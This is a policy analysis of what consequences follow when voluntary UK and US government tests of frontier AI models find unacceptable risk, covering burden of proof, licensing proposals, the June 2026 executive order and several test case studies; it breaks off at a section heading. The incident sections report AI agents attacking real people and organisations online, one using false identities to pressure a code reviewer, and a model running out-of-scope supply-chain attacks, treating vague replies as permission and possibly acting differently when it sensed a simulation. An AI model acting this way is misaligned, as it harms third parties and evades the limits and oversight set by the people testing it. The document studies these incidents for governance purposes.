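# What follows when a voluntary AI safety test finds unacceptable risk

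## From a test result to a consequence

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them often let outsiders test them before release. In Britain the tester is usually the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and in the United States it is usually the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and check whether the safeguards around those abilities work. These assessments are mostly voluntary, meaning that the developer may lawfully refuse them.

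It is much less clear what happens after a bad result. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of models with advanced hacking abilities. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*, a commentary that broadly welcomed the order, pointed out that it "does not lay out what will happen" if a model turns out to be unacceptably risky. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also says that the testing scheme may not be read as authority for mandatory licensing, the most obvious answer. Under mandatory licensing, nobody could build or release a model without the government's prior permission. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

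### Measuring, judging, deciding, enforcing

A worrying test result changes something only after four steps, which discussions of AI testing tend to treat as one. First, someone measures what the model can do or how well its safeguards work. Second, someone judges the measurement against a limit on risk. If the model with its present safeguards is over the limit, that judgement is a finding of unacceptable risk. Third, someone decides what to do, such as repairing the safeguards, delaying the release or going ahead regardless. Fourth, someone enforces the decision when the company would rather ignore it. A consequence is anything that happens to the model or its developer because of the finding, from a small repair to a ban.

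Measuring is the step open to the most people. The developer, a contractor or a government institute can do it, though outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model that is not yet on sale. Judging the result requires a limit to compare it with, so whoever sets the limit does much of the judging in advance. Developers set limits in their safety frameworks, the published documents that state which risks they test for and what they will do at each level. Governments can set limits too, although a government threshold may serve another purpose. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency sets a threshold for hacking ability. Crossing it only brings a model into the scheme for early government access and does not mean the model has been found too dangerous to release.

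By default, the developer decides how to respond to the result, because it controls the model. A government institute can only advise it, though that advice may carry weight with a company that sells to the government. Enforcement is the weakest part of voluntary schemes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, covers developers' own safety policies and the promises they made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit. It concludes that no institution can compel a developer to "modify, delay, or withdraw a deployment". That is a fair description of the promises, but it leaves out powers that a government may have under older statutes not written with AI in mind.

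The same body need not take all four steps. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, suggests that the best option might be to keep UK AISI as a separate source of expertise, modelled on the National Cyber Security Centre, and have it inform an independent regulator for frontier companies. One advantage is that companies may show more to testers who cannot punish them, though it is unclear how long this would last once the testers pass their results to a regulator that can.

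### Four successes in ten runs

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated company network, and it succeeds in four of ten attempts. The agreed limit is a success rate of 25%.

Ten runs are too few to show whether the model's true success rate is over the 25% limit, even though it succeeded in 40% of them. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates consistent with the result, runs from about 12% to about 74%, which includes the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 25% would succeed four or more times in ten about 22% of the time.

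The same test result can allow or block a release, depending on who has the burden of proof. The interval runs from 12% to 74%, and the limit is 25%. If the government must show that the model is over the limit, the developer may release it, because the bottom of the interval is below 25%. If the developer must show that the model is under the limit, it may not release the model, because the top of the interval is above 25%.

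With so few runs, this choice settles most of the possible outcomes. The government could prove its case only with six or more successes out of ten. The developer could not prove its case even with no successes in ten, because the interval would still reach about 31%. It would take thirteen runs with no successes to bring the top of the interval below 25%. Comparing the headline percentage directly with the limit is also a choice about how to treat doubt, and a fairly crude one. That rule would flag a model with a true rate of 20%, which is under the limit, about one time in three.

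More runs would reduce the uncertainty. Forty successes in 100 runs give an interval of about 30% to 50%, which is entirely above the limit, so the result would exceed it no matter who had the burden of proof. But more runs take time, and they can't show whether the simulated network resembles a real one or whether a more determined attacker would have got more out of the model.

Without the 25% limit, a result of four in ten would not show whether the risk was acceptable. The developer could call it expected and an official could call it alarming, and neither would be wrong, because nobody had said beforehand how much was too much. If they set a limit after seeing the result, they would be tempted to pick one that gave the answer they already wanted. If a limit exists but is kept secret, outsiders cannot check whether anyone applied it. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework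 in August 2026 and had still not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Thresholds also go out of date. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised policymakers to plan from the start for changing the thresholds' values and, where necessary, what they measure.

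### Between advice and permission

Purely voluntary testing and licensing are the two ends of a range. Roughly in order of how little they depend on the developer's goodwill, the arrangements are:

- Private advice: the tester tells the developer what it found, and the developer does as it sees fit.
- Publication: the tester or the developer makes the result public, and customers, investors and politicians react.
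- Agreed release conditions: the developer and the government settle terms, for instance that a small group of approved users gets the model first.
- Enforceable promises: the developer writes its own rules, and the law lets someone penalise it for breaking them.
- Audits required by law: an outside auditor checks the developer's conduct whether or not the developer would have invited one.
- Backstop powers: an official can act against a model or a company that does not cooperate, but has to make the first move.
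- Prior permission: the developer may not proceed until the government agrees.

The order is only rough. A damning publication may hurt a company more than a mild audit, and one country can use several of these measures at once. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a middle course, "trust but verify", built on transparency and third-party evaluation. American law is also somewhere in the middle. In *United States*, a November 2026 overview, Tam describes the federal measures as largely voluntary and places the binding duties at the state level. These include published safety frameworks in California and, from 2028, annual independent audits in Illinois.

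Proposals in Congress cover the upper end of the range of consequences, and they differ on who would bear the burden of proof. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to find that the model presents such a risk, and four successes against a simulated network would probably not support that finding.

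The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately attack a system). A test result alone, however bad, would therefore not trigger a shutdown.

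Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would put the burden of proof on companies, which would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Under these rules, the model in the example could not be released. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November Jayapal had not introduced the framework as a bill, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author was reworking it. It also reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, so support for such a power extends beyond people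 who want licences.

A country could also move along the range in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start by requiring developers to notify the government before large training runs, the computing jobs that produce a model. Regulators might later require a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and some runs might eventually need approval in advance, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do.

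### The dispute over licensing

A licence permits something that the law otherwise forbids. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues distinguish licensing, which involves a substantial official review before approval, from registration, which is closer to filling in a form so that the government knows who is doing what. They acknowledge that the distinction is less clear in practice, since some registration schemes are effectively licences.

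The case for licensing AI starts with enforcement. A developer that needs permission cannot market its model if officials do nothing, but under every weaker arrangement it can. The developer must also produce evidence that the model is safe before marketing it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes this as approval regulation and offers aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants as models. Guha and colleagues, who are wary of licensing, accept its basic logic in other fields: patients cannot tell in advance whether an unlicensed surgeon is safe, and governments may reasonably decline to take a nuclear operator's word for its precautions. They also report an argument from OpenAI researchers for licensing development as well as release, because someone could steal a dangerous model before it went on sale.

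The idea has had some unlikely supporters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order requiring advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, as medicines are. The White House later seemed to retreat from this, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre approval for AI models would slow innovation without improving safety* (2026). The paper accepts that the security concerns are legitimate but rejects pre-approval as the remedy.

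Opponents of licensing doubt that anyone can write the standard. A crash test works because engineers know what crashes look like. Guha and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are different, because developers do not build them for any one task and nobody knows the full range of uses when the licence would be due. Carpenter (2024) adds that regulators would struggle even to define the product, and that the harms involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can assign them sensible probabilities. This is a serious problem, but much of it also applies to voluntary tests, which need a written limit too. A narrow limit, on hacking or on help with biological weapons, also looks more feasible than a general standard of safety.

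Updates are harder to deal with because developers keep changing their models after release, and a licensing agency must specify which changes require a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has experimented with approving some planned changes to AI medical devices in advance, though Guha and colleagues doubt that its approach and timelines would suit frontier models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. That might help, because a company's duties would not lapse with each new version.

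The agency would need people able to set criteria, review applications and revoke licences, and Guha and colleagues doubted in 2023 that the government could hire and keep them. Government testing bodies now supply some of the measurement expertise. Reviews could also be slow. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application still took 10.1 months in 2018, and researchers suspected that the FDA had become faster partly by relying on less evidence. An agency would also have to watch for evasion. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the threshold. A developer could similarly aim just under a capability limit, or build its model abroad.

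The objection to licensing with the most evidence behind it is cost, though the evidence comes from other industries. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $985 million. Established companies can afford such costs but most newcomers can't, so a licence meant to restrain the largest AI developers might end up protecting them. Lawmakers can exempt small firms. The Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where an operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. But a firm's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its systems are, and OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

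The Cato Institute worries that officials would use licensing to punish companies they dislike, and considers the danger especially high for a product that generates speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the procedures built into approval regulation would protect an aggrieved developer. Much depends on whether the agency has to publish its criteria and give reasons for its decisions. A backstop power with neither requirement would leave at least as much room for retaliation as licensing, and the company might not learn of the objection until it was ordered to stop.

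## Testing by the UK and US government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI can only advise developers, so what happens after a bad result depends on the company, other parts of government, or public reaction. UK AISI published enough about its 2026 tests to show what several results changed, but CAISI has published much less.

### What the agreements provide

In May 2026 CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models not yet released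 to the public.

Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI a model before launch, often with the safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists on AI and national security. The work can take place in classified settings, and CAISI may also test the model after release. UK AISI works in much the same way. For its hacking tests, it can turn off a model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

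Testing a model without its safeguards shows roughly what a thief could get out of a stolen copy, or what a user could get after defeating the safeguards. It does not show how risky the finished product is, because that also depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat. An alarming result from such a test is therefore only part of the evidence for a finding of unacceptable risk, and the developer can reply that the public version would have blocked the behaviour.

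NIST does not mention any duty for developers to repair a fault, delay a launch or withdraw a model after a bad result, or any level of risk that would require these steps. It speaks of "driving voluntary product improvements" and of giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. British ministers have been blunter but have no more power. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, IT Pro reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, responded that the accompanying plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

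### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated networks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the company claimed that the model was too powerful for public release. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

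The harder test was The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated network where a model can practise a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

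UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because nobody was defending the test network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. But the result may understate the danger, because the model was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit on computing. A better-funded attacker might have got further.

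Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems. A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few runs, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before.

UK AISI's testing of Mythos Preview had no clear consequence for Anthropic. UK AISI mentions no repair to the model and no delay. Anthropic did hold back general release, and UK AISI's results may have encouraged it to, but the company could have reached the same decision from its own tests. UK AISI compared the model with earlier models and not with a limit on risk, so it never judged the model unacceptable. Its practical advice was for network owners to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs.

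### The July incident

In the next case, a routine test led to a security incident at UK AISI itself. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that the institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, AI agents (models working through many steps on their own) took actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

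In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American reported that the institute considered this its clearest example yet of an agent acting in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

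The counts imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs were not independent, so this large gap may overstate the difference between the models. One agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used, so some of the nine may have followed from the first.

The test conditions also make the result hard to interpret. UK AISI had turned off the filters, opened the internet connection and given no specific instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made it look as if no permitted solution existed. Some agents also misbehaved when they had correct instructions, so the mistake cannot explain all of the misbehaviour. UK AISI could not tell how far the agents treated the targets as real.

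UK AISI documented changes only to its own work. It promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each run and better checks that the tasks were solvable. It had also worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI's blog lists a later update on its security changes, dated 1 October, and an inquiry into Mythos 5's behaviour, dated 23 October.

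Anthropic said it planned to check the transcripts for signs that its model's aims had departed from what the company intended. OpenAI published its own account, in which it stressed that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. UK AISI's report mentions no change to either model. Neither launch could be delayed, because some customers already had access to both models.

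### GPT-6 Astra before and after its release

UK AISI applied lessons from earlier incidents when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, this time entirely inside a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. These attacks were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

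UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. UK AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and acted differently because of them. This could have made it either more reckless or more careful, so it's unclear whether 29.2% is too high or too low as a guide to real use.

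OpenAI reported more reassuring results from its own tests, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, because a model can break fewer rules on average and still behave worse on long hacking tasks with its filters off. But anyone who saw only one result would get the wrong idea about the other.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main document on the model's tests and safeguards, on 3 September. UK AISI published its results on 28 September, so for 25 days the public had OpenAI's account but not the institute's. OpenAI may well have known the results sooner, but neither organisation's account shows that the results delayed the release.

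OpenAI restricted access to Astra's hacking abilities. It attributed the safeguards to its own investigation, which had concluded that the model met the "critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. The safeguards had to address both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. UK AISI had measured the latter, so it is reasonable to suspect that its results mattered, but OpenAI's explanation does not depend on them. On 9 September the company also revised its system card to warn that an absence of observed failures in its own evaluations did not prove the model reliable in every setting.

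### Whether repair and publicity are enough

The best evidence that weaknesses found in testing get fixed comes from work on safeguards. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes how UK AISI works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models are widely used. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of about 40 times.

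That is a substantial gain, because many people could not carry out an attack that takes hours of expert work. But UK AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested. The figure also does not separate the repairs that UK AISI prompted from those that the developers would have made anyway.

A jailbreak is also an unusually easy finding for a company to accept, because the developer wants to fix it too and can usually do so without giving up anything it sells. Hacking skill is harder to deal with, since defenders need much the same skill to find and fix weaknesses. A developer can filter its use or limit who gets it, but removing it would make the product worse. For behaviour like Astra's, there may be no fix available. UK AISI describes finding kinds of failure that have not occurred in earlier models as an open technical question.

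Publicizing a test result can prompt action before the problem is fixed, though often by someone other than the developer. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI again listed serious limits: the filters were off, no security team was watching, and a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended.

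OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, and that wider access required extra security checks. The article does not attribute these protections to UK AISI's result.

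The clearest response came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to reconsider their defences. It warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and advised disconnecting systems that did not need to be online. The advice was useful, and British organisations might have received it later without the test. However, much of the work of dealing with a more dangerous model therefore fell to the people who run networks, while OpenAI continued to sell the model.

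The results had reached the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, before he spoke to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he called for humans to keep control of AI. He could only ask the companies to be transparent and to work with UK AISI.

Publicity also depends on the institutes publishing what they find. NIST gave the total number of CAISI evaluations without listing the models or the results. CAISI had released assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, but had revealed little about how it evaluates models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. An institute needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, so it can publish a harsh result without losing access to the next one. Publishing a harsh result about an unreleased American model could put its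 access to later models at risk. This gives the institute an incentive to soften its results, especially when the findings are serious. There is no sign that either institute has softened a result for this reason, and UK AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and Astra were unflattering.

Repairing and publicizing ordinary flaws seems to be enough. It is unknown whether this would be enough for a model that testers considered too dangerous to release, because UK AISI did not publicly say in any of these cases that a developer should hold a model back. Companies' willingness to fix jailbreaks is weak evidence that they would give up a launch.

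### Access that others can take away

UK AISI's access became less certain in September 2026, when Anthropic did not provide it with Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

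Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. This fits the White House request but does not confirm that the company was following it. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

IT Pro later reported that UK AISI was again receiving major American models before release, and its test of GPT-6.2 Astra supports that report. The British government had no legal power to demand the models while access was interrupted. The dispute had little to do with UK AISI's findings. An institute can lose access because another government objects, even if it is careful, discreet and on good terms with developers.

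CAISI has an advantage here because American officials want the models to go to American testers first, but no statute establishes it as a permanent body. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported in July that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had called on Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST by law. Until Congress does, an administration can redirect the centre fairly easily. One has already turned the former US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and revised the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match new instructions from the Commerce Secretary.

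Its leadership has been just as unsettled. Collin Burns left as director after less than a week. The Washington Post reported that the White House had removed him after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be interim, so his departure may have been less chaotic than it looks.

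CAISI's influence within the government was also uncertain. In July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, although the Commerce Department took part. After the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models in June, the Commerce Secretary made the decision to lift the ban, though CAISI's testing may have contributed to it.

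Burns's removal may do more lasting damage than the other changes. Many of the people who best understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them. If a past job at one of those companies can get a director removed within days, CAISI will find it harder to hire people who can tell when a developer's explanation of a bad result is wrong.

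## The June 2026 US executive order and the limited release of GPT-5.6

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a second route for government testing in the United States, and its text does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work and need only consult NIST, CAISI's parent body. By the end of June, the White House had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, although the testing scheme in the order did not yet exist.

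### What the order sets up

The version in the Federal Register gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmarking process for testing models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST is not on that list. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn how its model scored.

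They also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as coming just before public release. A developer that handed over a model on 1 September and allowed the full period would give it to partners on 1 October, and the order does not say how long the public would wait after that.

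The delay is meant to give defenders a head start. Another part of the order directs CISA to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A high score could therefore lead to more defenders getting access to a model. The order treats time as the main remedy for dangerous hacking ability, which makes some sense because people can repair software once they know about a weakness. This approach makes much less sense for biological weapons, which the order's benchmark does not cover.

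This also helps explain why the order sets no level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back, attaches no consequence to an alarming result, and includes no appeal procedure. Under a closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court to contest a designation or to make officials finish a review on time. The developer might still be able to sue under another law.

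Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The clause does not forbid such a requirement, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. An official who wanted to block a model would therefore need to use a different statute. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market.

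Politico published a leaked, nearly identical draft of the order on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of an even earlier draft that would have made the scheme compulsory. Each reported change reduced the demands on developers, though the shorter review period also gives defenders less time to repair their systems.

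### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the model would go to a small group first because the federal government had asked for it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

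The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which might just mean that OpenAI sent officials a list. But Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time. If the memo was accurate, officials could veto individual customers, which goes further than the order's language about collaborating to select partners.

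OpenAI attributed the limited launch to the government's request, the model's large advance in ability, and the fact that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might misuse it. Altman's public post suggests that the request was decisive. He called the limited preview "bad news" and said it had replaced the open launch OpenAI was planning.

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fell below the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, so by the company's own standard the model was not too dangerous to release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The White House may have had a stricter limit in mind, but it had not published one, and the threshold required by the order was not due for another five weeks. The GPT-5.6 launch therefore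 changed without any public finding against the model. UK AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra did produce an alarming result, but it had no clear effect on that model's release.

The government seems to have had no legal basis for the request beyond its freedom to ask. The voluntary framework was unfinished, and the order disclaims any power to require permission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. However, the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused. OpenAI told customers that a short preview was the "strongest path to broader availability".

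That explanation fits a company that feared an order, but it also fits one that wanted good relations with officials while they designed the new scheme. Companies also stage releases for their own reasons, as Anthropic did in April with Claude Mythos Preview, before the executive order existed.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began. It is unclear why the limit ended. Officials may have seen a reassuring test result or decided that the partners had had enough time. Other developers could learn from the episode to expect a request, but not what their models would have to do to satisfy it.

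OpenAI accepted the limit but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including the people who defend networks. It wanted a repeatable process for future models, which the framework was supposed to provide.

### The August framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on 4 August officials went through the final version with a wider group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

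Most of what outsiders know about the framework's content comes from unnamed people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models, which developers keep on their own servers, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

The framework differs from the order in two ways. The order's definition depends only on hacking ability, while the framework's "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The order also makes no exception for open-weight models, while the framework reportedly leaves them out and says that nothing in it restricts them after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering adding open-weight models later.

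The exclusion is odd because early testing matters more for open models. A developer can restrict access to a closed model after release but cannot recall the copies of an open one. Nolan points out that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that most worry Washington, though their developers would have had little reason to volunteer. Some American companies that make open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

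During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the government take part, so no single agency is responsible for the outcome. These officials encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but developers then learn of bad results when they have the least time to act on them and the most to lose from a delay.

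Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a significant restriction, because companies use unreleased models in their own work and outside rules rarely cover that use. But the order asked for insider-risk protections when the government has access to a model, so the limit may apply to government employees instead. The reported details don't cover what happens after a bad result.

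The order says that the benchmarking process is classified but does not say that the framework is. In August a White House official told Axios that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. CBS News noted in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say whether one had happened. The public knew that GPT-6 Astra had been reviewed because Altman chose to mention it, calling the process "productive".

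In mid-October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to UK AISI because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold their newest models from the institute.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then went to court (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government refused to release anything, despite an agreement between the two sides in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account is from a small website, Bot Mutiny. Its *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes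 an index that the government supplied on 30 October, listing 30 records and 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

The grounds for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what officials said and did in August. The government relied partly on Exemption 1, which protects classified information, though the official's remark to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified. It also relied on Exemption 5, which protects internal government communications such as drafts and legal advice, though officials had already gone through the framework with companies. One possible explanation is that part of the document describes the classified threshold. That would justify blacking out some lines, but the government maintains that it cannot separate out any part for release.

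The results of government testing have also become harder to see. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

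### Whether this amounts to licensing

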